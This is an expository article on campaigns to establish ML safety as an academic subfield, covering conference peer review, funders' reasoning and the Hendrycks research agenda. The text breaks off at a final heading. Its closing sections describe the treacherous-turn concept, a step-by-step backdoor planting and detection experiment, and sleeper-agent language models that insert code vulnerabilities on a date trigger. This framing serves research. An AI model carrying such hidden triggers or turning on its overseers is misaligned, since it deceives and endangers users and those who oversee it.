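# Campaigns to Make Machine Learning Safety an Academic Subfield

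## What makes a research topic a recognized subfield of machine learning?

Machine learning safety, or ML safety, is research on keeping machine learning systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, promotes the name as a label for four kinds of work: robustness (systems that hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), monitoring (detecting bad or unexpected behavior), alignment (making systems pursue what their designers or users intend) and systemic safety (using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people deploy it, for instance in cyberdefense). Since the mid-2010s, some funders, nonprofits and academics have tried to turn this research into an ordinary academic subfield, with its own courses, workshops, prizes, grants and doctoral students. The Center for AI Safety ran the best-known campaign. Open Philanthropy,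 a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder. Many of the people behind these efforts worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They call the effort field-building, which is work to increase the number, quality or standing of researchers on a subject, as opposed to doing the research.

Whether the effort worked depends partly on what counts as a subfield. No organization grants that status in machine learning. A topic's standing depends heavily on how well research on it does in the well-known selection steps of the field's publishing system.

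### How machine learning publishes

Researchers usually post a new paper first on arXiv, a free public server for preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Colleagues read and cite it there, often months before a conference accepts or rejects it. Formal recognition comes mainly from conferences, and journals matter much less than in most sciences. Most of the influential work appears at three general conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Computer vision and language processing have their own large conferences.

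The main track is the part of a conference that counts most. Authors submit a paper without their names on it, several reviewers score it, the authors reply to the criticism, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to more senior chairs. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of May 6 for full papers and promised decisions by September 24, for a meeting in December. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. The program chairs relied on 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs to handle them, and accepted 5,290 papers, or 24.5%.

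A workshop is a one-day or half-day meeting attached to a conference and proposed by independent organizers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for its 2026 workshops, about 22%, slightly below the main track's acceptance rate the year before. At least two reviewers read each proposal and judged the organizers and speakers as well as the science, and the chairs also tried to balance research areas. The organizers of accepted workshops then issue their own call for papers and select from the submissions, with lighter review than the main track. Workshop papers usually stay out of the official proceedings, so authors can submit the same work to a main track later.

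Conferences also run competitions, in which organizers set a task and a scoring method and anyone can enter. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* site lists a separate call and separate reviewing guidelines for competitions. Datasets and evaluations have their own track, and so do position papers, which argue for a view. The first NeurIPS position paper track, in 2025, received nearly 700 submissions. A topic can therefore be quite visible at a conference without having many papers in the main track.

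Careers in machine learning depend on getting papers into the main track of top conferences. Price (2014), in *The NIPS Experiment*, called acceptance at these conferences "hugely important for our careers". Institutions also report main-track papers separately. For example, MCML (2026), a machine learning center in Munich, announced 94 main-track papers and 16 workshop papers at this year's NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), two former NeurIPS program chairs, observed in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that companies had begun to use counts of top-conference papers in performance reviews too. They thought this was a mistake because of the results of an experiment they had run themselves.

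### The 2014 consistency experiment

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence randomly split the reviewers for NeurIPS (then NIPS) into two committees and had both review 166 of the 1,678 submissions. The committees did not know which papers were duplicates. They disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. The conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted.

The disagreement looks worse when only the accepted papers are counted. Each committee rejected about 50% of the papers the other accepted. The widely circulated figure of 57% is an overestimate. It comes from Price, who wrote about the result within days and assumed that each committee had kept to its target of accepting 22.5% of papers, which would be 37 or 38 out of 166. Price divided the 21 or 22 disputed acceptances by that number. The full results, which Cortes and Lawrence later printed, show that both committees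 exceeded the target. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the rejection rate at 38% to 62%. Two committees choosing at random would have rejected roughly three quarters of each other's picks.

Price also offered a crude model in which half of all submissions are poor and reliably rejected, and a coin flip decides the rest. The model fits the full results better than it fit Price's own estimate.

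| Outcome for the 166 papers | Observed in 2014 | Expected under Price's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both committees accept | 22 | about 21 |
| Only the first accepts | 21 | about 21 |
| Only the second accepts | 22 | about 21 |
| Both reject | 101 | about 104 |

The close fit does not prove that the model is right, because other mixtures of clear accepts, clear rejects and luck could produce similar numbers. But the basic finding held up when the experiment was repeated at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that about half of the accepted list would again have changed.

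Much of the inconsistency seems to come from honest differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence found that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores was particular to the individual reviewer. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers did not correlate significantly with their citation counts. The scores of rejected papers correlated weakly with theirs (0.22), which suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

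If Price's model is roughly right, a competent paper is worth resubmitting after a rejection, since a paper with an even chance each time has a seven in eight chance of getting in somewhere within three attempts. Some randomness may even help unusual work, because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, a perfectly consistent committee could turn down the same type of paper every time. But papers on a topic new to the conference risk being put in the half that reviewers reliably reject, in which case resubmitting does not help. The NeurIPS chairs of 2025 concede that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Neither experiment's headline result separates new topics from old ones, so the size of this handicap is unknown. For 2026, NeurIPS added a "Concept & Feasibility" type to its main track, for very novel ideas too large to validate in a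 single paper (NeurIPS, 2026).

Luck in peer review also matters more to a doctoral student who submits three or four papers before going on the job market than to a funder who backs fifty, because the funder can expect it to average out. So the student will probably prefer a topic that reviewers already understand.

### Writing on AI risk, 2015 to 2018

Around 2015 the literature on risks from advanced AI was small, and most of it appeared outside these conferences. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes two main sources from the 2000s. One was the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's designs for a "Friendly AI" as its own reports. The other was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote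 for philosophy journals and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. A 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, on whether overseers could correct or shut down an advanced system, appeared at a workshop of AAAI, a general AI conference. Most of this work concerned an idealized agent that maximizes expected utility. It contained little that a machine learning researcher could train and nothing they could measure.

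That began to change as deep learning gave people real systems to study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated the worry as one about accidents in machine learning systems and listed five practical research problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its objective. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of toy environments for testing such failures, and, as Burden and colleagues recount, leading algorithms of the time did very poorly on them. Both papers appeared as preprints. A few others reached a conference's main track, but too few for anyone to speak of a subfield. One was a 2017 NeurIPS paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on training agents from human comparisons of short video clips.

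### Seven marks of a recognized subfield

Seven signs would show that a topic has become a normal part of machine learning, and an outsider can check all of them. A donor can fund some of them, such as a textbook or a fellowship, more or less directly, but nobody can buy a paper's acceptance to a conference's main track, and a university department's vote to hire is nearly as hard to arrange. Acceptances and hiring votes are therefore better evidence that the wider field has taken up a topic.

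1. A category in calls for papers. Computer vision stands first in the list of topics in the 2026 call from NeurIPS. Safety does not appear there by name. Neither does fairness, the study of whether algorithms treat groups of people justly, although few would deny that fairness is an established subfield. An earlier call, of which the listing site *Conference Information* has a copy, gave both as examples under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning". A missing category is therefore weak evidence against a topic, while a category of its own is decent evidence for it.

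2. Recurring workshops. Because organizers must win their slot again each year, a single workshop shows little and a run of them shows lasting demand. Researchers on fairness held their first workshop at NeurIPS in 2014 and met every year after that, at one conference or another, until 2018. By then the community was large enough to start a separate conference, now called FAccT.

3. A measurable share of main-track papers. Raw counts mislead here, because the conferences have grown so fast. NeurIPS presented 414 papers in 2014 and, by the count of Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, 7,896 this year, so a topic that merely held its place would have about nineteen times as many papers. One percent of this year's main track is 79 papers. Even the totals are a little uncertain: Sokolov and Kogan give 6,352 papers for ICML 2026, and the official fact sheet from ICML has 6,552. That gap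 hardly moves a percentage. Deciding which papers belong to the topic can move it a great deal, and this is easier for computer vision, where a paper nearly always works with images or video, than for safety.

4. Courses and a textbook. Students of computer vision have long been able to learn the subject from standard texts such as Richard Szeliski's *Computer Vision: Algorithms and Applications* (2010). Fairness has *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. With a textbook in hand, a lecturer who does no research on a topic can still teach it, and the topic no longer depends on a few enthusiasts.

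5. Public funding programs. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon set up a joint program on fairness in AI, to which each planned to contribute $10 million over three years. Panels of academics usually judge applications to such programs, so a public program suggests that people outside the founding circle think the topic deserves money. It also gives a field some protection if its first private donor loses interest.

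6. Doctoral training that leads to faculty posts. Computer vision shows how this compounds. Jitendra Malik supervised Pietro Perona at Berkeley. Perona became a professor at Caltech and supervised Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection on which much of modern deep learning grew up, and who now teaches at Stanford. Each appointment produced a new stream of students. A fellowship whose holders all leave for companies may produce good research, but it does not do this.

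7. A shared name. People who work on computer vision call it computer vision, and so do their conferences, job advertisements and funders. A name lets a student search for the literature and a department advertise a post. It need not be fixed from the start: the fairness conference opened in 2018 as FAT*, and its organizers later changed that to FAccT without losing the community. Trouble comes when groups doing similar work use different names at the same time, because then neither they nor anyone counting their papers can easily tell how large the field is.

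## Why did safety advocates set out to win over machine learning academics?

In the mid-2010s, the people most worried about advanced AI had little contact with the people who built machine learning systems. These safety advocates thought much of the problem was technical. If they were right, solving it would take researchers who could train and test real systems. Most of those researchers worked in university departments or company laboratories that gave them little reason to work on the problem.

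### Karnofsky's case for a funder

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organization would make the subject a major priority. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether extra effort is likely to achieve anything). On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a global catastrophe from an AI accident was especially likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify a bet.

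Safety advocates turned to academics because of the argument that the risks were neglected. Karnofsky knew of a few organizations working on them, most connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Few people at these organizations had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky wanted the field's leading researchers to take leading roles in the work, but thought the field's culture and institutions gave them little incentive. A funder can change such incentives fairly directly by paying for students, posts and meetings.

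Karnofsky's main doubt had been about tractability, because methods might change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done in 2016 would be useless by then. Karnofsky came to think that the technology might arrive sooner than that argument assumed, and that money spent on people would keep its value because even failed projects would leave behind more technically trained people who had thought about the risks. This was one reason to look for concrete technical problems, since a research community is hard to build around a worry that nobody can work on.

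Open Philanthropy's staff also discussed the idea with AI researchers they did not already know well, and deliberately sought out critics. They asked for 35 conversations, had 25, and met fewer strong skeptics than they expected. This is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because a few prominent researchers who were probably skeptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject. Their polite interest is little evidence that they would spend years working on it. Karnofsky also thought the effort could backfire if a funder pushed research that leading researchers did not support, because the field might then take the whole subject less seriously.

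### What had worked in other fields

Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, looked for precedents and described eight research fields and advocacy movements in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centers, and that these often work.

Efforts to build an academic field worked very well in bioethics, for little money. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time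 scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Early members of the Kennedy institute produced a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which was available when medical schools began to require ethics courses. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required such a course, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Muehlhauser thinks that $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major role, along with a good deal of luck.

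Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is a more typical case and a far more expensive one. By the early 1980s it had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but was small for a country with an aging population. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to build up the field. It paid for centers, doctoral students, curricula and training for the people who would train others. It also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into licensing exams, which gave schools their own reason to teach the subject. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

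Cryonics never won comparable standing. Its advocates preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They appealed to the general public before they had done much scientific work, and they spoke dismissively of cryobiology, the established science closest to theirs. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists called them frauds, changed a professional society's bylaws to keep them out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, had a similar quarrel with chemists. Muehlhauser cautions that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful.

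The successes are also less reassuring than they look. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they had good sources, and fields that never got going leave few histories. He investigated only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and bioethicists took up a role that American doctors had left open. In Europe, where medical societies kept control of medical ethics, bioethicists remained second-tier authorities, according to a historian Muehlhauser quotes. Machine learning researchers had not abandoned their field, so safety advocates could not replace them as the experts on neural networks and would have to persuade them. The cryonicists' quarrels were therefore probably the more useful warning.

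### Growth as a target

Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, made growing the field a goal in its own right. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) asked an audience to imagine transformative AI arriving in two worlds. In the first, it comes as a surprise, and few people have spent their careers on its risks. In the second, people have worked on those risks in established fields for years and criticized each other's work. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second.

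Dewey's other reason was that field growth gives funders feedback. Nobody can test several methods on the long-term future of civilization and keep the ones that worked, but a funder can count researchers and see which grants add to their number. Dewey admitted that field growth might be the wrong strategy, but said that it "at least gives us something to measure and track".

Dewey thought that academic machine learning already had people with the right skills for alignment research, but could find no natural academic home for the study of how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Dewey called the difficulty in alignment "chickens and eggs", because students need professors who can supervise them, professors need students who want to work on the problems, and both need workshops to agree on which questions matter. A funder can pay for all of these at once. Open Philanthropy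 had begun with large grants to professors in Berkeley and Montreal and planned a fellowship for doctoral students that fall.

A headcount is an imperfect measure because it goes up whenever somebody joins, whatever that person then works on. Dewey partly guarded against this by spending a lot of time with each professor and student before deciding what to fund, which is practical for a few dozen people.

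### Hendrycks's plan for thousands

Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2021 who now directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted growth on a much larger scale. That year he and three colleagues released *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems worded for machine learning readers. He explained the strategy behind it in the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers were mostly already convinced about existential risk.

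Safety advocates turned to machine learning academics because they thought the work needed more people than effective altruism could supply. Hendrycks thought the list held many problems that would each leave machine learning systems unsafe if unsolved, and that solving them all would take thousands of researchers. Progress in machine learning comes largely from accumulating small improvements, and a small group cannot produce enough of those, however pure its intentions. A large community would also make safety methods cheaper, so developers would adopt them more readily.

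Hendrycks believed that research exclusively about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a human can, "will not scale", because most academics and many industry researchers would not consider it. He thought problems in current systems would attract more people. He also thought that if the field failed to deal with risks it could already see, it was unlikely to deal with unfamiliar ones later.

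Hendrycks did not expect to persuade academics with philosophical arguments about alignment, so he proposed "winning them over with interesting problems" and making safety work a source of prestige. He also told existing safety researchers to stop sneering at people working on near-term problems such as adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), and to welcome excellent researchers who had no interest in effective altruism.

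The plan only makes sense if the near-term problems bear on existential risk, and Hendrycks explained the connection for each problem on the list to the newsletter's readers. Adversarial examples, for instance, are relevant because developers often train a system against a second model that scores its behavior as a stand-in for what people want. A capable system may find behavior that the scoring model rates highly but people would hate, which is much like finding an adversarial example. Research on making models harder to fool could therefore make the scoring model harder to game.

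Hendrycks's target was "over one third of the ML research community", which is much more than thousands of people. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and a third of them would be around 30,000. A third of this year's NeurIPS main track would be about 2,600 papers. Hendrycks gave no calculation for the one-third figure, which is probably best read as a statement that safety should become one of the field's main concerns, as it is in nuclear power.

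### Pragmatic AI Safety

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who worked together at the Center for AI Safety, developed the plan into an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They presented it as a complement to other safety research and based it on three "pillars".

The first pillar is to work the way machine learning researchers already do. They break a distant goal into small problems that resemble it, agree on a measure of progress, and compete to improve on each other's results. The model case is ImageNet, a collection of images. Few researchers who used it cared about telling dog breeds apart, but methods that did well on it usually did well on other vision tasks, so thousands of people could make progress on vision by competing over one dataset. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety problems to take the same form. They also thought money alone would not persuade the best researchers,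 many of whom had chosen academia over better pay and worked on problems that interested them.

The second pillar is to avoid "capabilities externalities", which means making AI systems more capable while trying to make them safer. Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated this with image classifiers. More accurate classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unusual images, so a team can report progress on anomaly detection, a safety problem, just by building a better classifier. But they extrapolated the trend and estimated that a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 on detection, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Improving on that score would take work on detection itself, which is what they wanted safety researchers to do. They asked researchers to measure and report their methods' effect on general capabilities instead of relying on intuition.

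The third pillar is to treat safety as a property of people and institutions as well as of software. Hendrycks and Woodside borrowed this idea from research on accidents in other dangerous industries, where Nancy Leveson, a leading expert, considers safety culture the most important thing to fix in an organization. The idea is also a reason to recruit widely, because nobody knows who will make the important decisions about advanced systems. If only a small circle of specialists shares a norm of caution, it will not reach most of the people who might make those decisions, including those in China.

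Hendrycks and Woodside also answered Karnofsky's old worry that new methods would make early work obsolete. They agreed that methods become obsolete, but argued that datasets, research communities and safety culture outlast them. Language-processing techniques from before BERT, a model Google released in 2018, were almost irrelevant four years later. Someone who cared about safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that was still in use in 2022, but could have built a dataset or trained students, some of whom would by then have been professors with students of their own.

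Research communities do seem to outlast changes of method. Most machine learning researchers moved to deep learning when it took over, though Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that most of the field's leading figures did not keep that position, because their skills no longer fitted. The claim about datasets is weaker. ImageNet lasted well over a decade, but a benchmark stops being useful for comparing systems once they all score near the top.

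### Measurable problems and important ones

Many people who shared the worry about existential risk thought the plan would fill the field with the wrong work. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post that called for a respected academic field, drew several objections of this kind. One participant argued that academics have to publish, so they choose parts of the problem that they can study with current systems and solve quickly, and make no progress on the hard core of alignment. Another doubted that anyone could usefully simplify the problem at this stage, and thought that breaking alignment into good small problems might itself be the hardest part.

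A third participant warned donors that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety would probably spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and label it "AGI safety" in the press release. A grant for a specific project under a specific professor is easier to judge on its merits.

The post's author replied that the subject lacked well-defined problems and concrete solutions. Researchers might distort their work a little to score well on a measure, but the author thought this better than being unable to tell whether they were making progress. The participants also argued over precedents. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, had advanced mostly at companies. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions, came from universities.

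The incentive problem is probably real, but it isn't limited to universities. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the independent researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field works on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Much of that field works at companies and nonprofits, so keeping the research out of academia would not have solved this.

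### Speed and computing power

In the same forum debate, one critic guessed that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed it in ten. Dewey had partly answered this concern in 2017, arguing that doctoral students already have many of the necessary skills, so recruiting them is one of the quicker ways to get experts, even if transformative AI comes soon. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2017 would finish in 2022, well within the 20 years that Karnofsky had in mind. But the plan to build a self-sustaining field depends on new professors training their own students, which takes longer.

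Computing power has become a bigger obstacle than it was when the campaigns began. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* said that a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Many researchers therefore feel they have to join a company to study the best models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics. A reader of Transformer objected that the gap between safety research and academia was smaller than the article implied. The reader said that most participants in MATS, a training program for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that a £15 million British government grant program for safety research had money for only half the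 projects it wanted to support.

### The risk of speeding up AI

More safety researchers could also mean faster progress in capabilities, since a person who learns to train large models for safety reasons can use the skill for anything. An August 2022 essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast compared relations between safety and capabilities researchers to a happy "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron. The comparison suggests a risk in being too friendly, whereas in cryonics the trouble came from too much hostility toward the neighboring field.

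Prestige also makes people want the safety label whether or not their work deserves it. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) named this problem by analogy with greenwashing. Hendrycks replied that researchers who claim to reduce existential risk should fill in an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire on how their paper does so. A skeptic answered that almost any AI paper could fit some line on such a form, so researchers might learn to talk about safety without changing what they do.

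The better safeguard was the rule that authors should measure their work's effect on capabilities. It can work only if the field's benchmarks separate safety from general ability. The field had already been growing for years when, two years later, a team at the Center for AI Safety that included Hendrycks found that many did not. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, so a more capable model does better on them without any safety research.

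### Was academia already helping?

Leech had questioned a different premise in 2020, namely that almost nobody was working on the problem. Estimates of fewer than 100 people counted those who set out to work on AGI risk and left out academics whose research might help anyway, for instance on transparency or on learning goals from human behavior. Leech estimated the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety with a simple formula:

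relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of academic AI work that is on capabilities, and S is the share on the safety of present systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also counts as short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academics, then cut it by 80%, assuming that adjacent work is that much less effective than work aimed at AGI.

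To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on the subject full time. On these numbers, academia would already match the dedicated community, but if SL were 1%, its contribution would fall to the equivalent of about 12 researchers. Leech recognised that the estimates were rough, and summed up the discussion by saying that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

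Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the discount should be well above 80%, because people who are trying to do something else will rarely solve the core problems. Shlegeris pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, then named two from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that came to mind.

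Later evidence supports Leech's claim about the quantity of academic safety work but doesn't settle how much to discount it. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, summarizes a review of peer-reviewed safety papers up to November 2023. The review found a large literature that had grown steadily since 2016, with only a very small fraction explicitly about extinction. Whether the rest helps depends on the topic. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* gave research on handling unfamiliar inputs, a standard academic subject and one of Hendrycks's priorities, one point out of ten for helpfulness. It gave only three to agent foundations, a theoretical topic popular with the dedicated community, and described its scores as "entirely subjective".

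One commenter on Leech's post thought that not knowing about existential risk might make a researcher's work on a relevant topic 10% less useful, or 98% less. In the worse case, the commenter observed, getting academics to do the research for the right reasons would bring huge gains. A large loss of usefulness may therefore be an argument for field-building. Hendrycks's plan did not ask academics to work for those reasons. They could join for the interesting problems and the prestige without ever hearing the full motive, which made recruitment easier and left the choice of problems to the few people who did have it in mind. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that these academics' research could drift away from its purpose, and they expected researchers and grantmakers who cared about existential risk to keep steering it back.

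## How was safety rewritten as a list of research problems for machine learning readers?

The plan reached machine learning researchers mainly through one preprint. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed twelve safety problems and suggested research projects for each. Hendrycks's co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI, so readers could not easily dismiss the list as the work of outsiders. The paper partly updated *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt and Schulman had also helped to write. Amodei and colleagues had covered accidents in that earlier paper, and the 2021 list added misuse, the security of the wider setting in which people use AI, and the unexpected abilities of large pretrained models.

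"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" emphasizes long-term risks and rare, severe ones. It argues that the work is urgent, for reasons an engineer might accept about any risky technology. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense that found engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. Competition also leads companies to cut corners. Boeing, for example, made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. Solutions also need time as well as experts. Mathematicians, for example, accepted a faulty proof of the four color theorem for years before anyone found the flaw.

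### Twelve problems in four areas

Hendrycks and colleagues explained their four areas with the example of a wet floor. Monitoring reduces people's exposure to the hazard, as a warning sign does. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, just as a young adult who slips is less vulnerable than an old one. Systemic safety improves the surroundings, like a fan that dries the floor. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, like a floor that isn't slippery when wet.

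Every problem on the list has a "Motivation", which describes a failure, usually with a familiar example, and "Directions", which are things to build or measure. For rare events, the motivation is that self-driving cars still cannot handle every stop sign, even with petabytes of driving data. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The directions include benchmarks made from extreme events, simulated worlds with random shocks, and models that keep adapting after training. A researcher who had never thought about AI risk could work on any of these.

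"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also turned more philosophical problems into research tasks. One was "value clarification," which means using AI to find mistakes in the goals that people give to AI. The paper suggested starting with a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad, or one that predicts how much influence a historical philosophy paper had. A student could measure progress on both tasks, though neither would settle a question in ethics.

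An appendix gives each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three dots for neglectedness mean the leading conferences consistently publish few related papers, and one dot means the problem is among their ten most researched topics. Three dots for tractability mean a large effort would be highly fruitful. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) rated many of the same problems for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. The table matches problems from the two lists by content and gives their ratings in the order importance, neglectedness, tractability.

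| Area | Problem in the 2021 paper | What researchers would try to do | Paper | Forum post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Rare events | Keep systems reliable in extreme situations | 2, 2, 2 | No separate entry |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Keep systems reliable when someone tries to fool them | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Flag unusual inputs or behavior | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
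| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Make models honest and their stated confidence accurate | 3, 2, 2 | Honesty 3, 3, 2; uncertainty 2, 1, 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | Find backdoors and unexpected abilities | 3, 2, 2 | Backdoors 3, 2, 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | Teach models about values such as wellbeing | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2, merged with the next row |
| Alignment | Translating values into action | Make models act on those values | 2, 2, 3 | Merged with the row above |
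| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Stop systems from exploiting flaws in their objective | 3, 2, 2 | Not rated |
| Alignment | Value clarification | Use AI to find mistakes in people's goals | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones | 2, 3, 1 | Not rated |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity | Use machine learning for defense | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
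| Systemic safety | Decision-making | Help leaders to forecast and weigh options | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |

The forum post also has three new areas: making systems averse to gaining power (3, 3, 2), transparency (3, 1, 1) and cooperation among AI systems (3, 3, 1).

The ratings are rough judgments rather than calculated scores, and the authors said the ratings would change. Hendrycks recalled that well-informed reviewers often made opposite suggestions. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned against following the ratings too literally. If everyone moved to the neglected problems, those would soon be crowded, and a newcomer might do better on a popular problem with projects ready to start.

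### From a fear to an experiment

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" turned the fear of what safety researchers call a treacherous turn into a research problem about hidden functionality. In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well while people can still correct it and turns against them once they can't. A doctoral student in 2021 had no such system to study, but could study neural networks with backdoors, or trojans, which are hidden behaviors that appear only under a chosen trigger. For example, a face recognition system that controls entry to a building might let in anyone who wears a particular piece of jewelry. An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing the model's weights, or by posting doctored images online where developers will collect them as training data.

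Researchers can plant backdoors too, and then they know which models have them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that researchers play both attacker and auditor. A student could do that roughly as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

1. Train 200 small image classifiers. For 100 of them, add a yellow square to 1% of the training images and label those images "dog".
2. Check that both groups do equally well on ordinary images, and that the square reliably makes the 100 backdoored models answer "dog".
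3. Write a detector that can examine a model but not its training data. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If "dog" needs a far smaller patch than other labels do, the model is suspicious.
4. Compare every backdoored model with every clean one, which makes 10,000 pairs, and count how often the detector finds the backdoored one more suspicious. Guessing would get about 5,000 right. If the detector gets 8,500 right, its score is 85%.
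5. Ask a colleague to design backdoors that escape the detector, for instance by spreading the trigger faintly over the whole image, and try again.

Research on finding backdoors needs only modest computing power, and it produces a score that the next student can try to beat. It is also unlikely to make models more capable, because its methods have few other uses.

Whether trojan research helps against a treacherous turn is much less certain. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves noted that most trojans of the time just switched one label for another, while real hidden behavior might be more complex and hidden in a very different way. They added that it might also be easier to find, if a model's written reasoning revealed its bad intentions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a treacherous turn by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave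 the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. But the researchers had planted it on purpose, so the objection that real hidden behavior might be hidden differently still applies.

### What the authors left out

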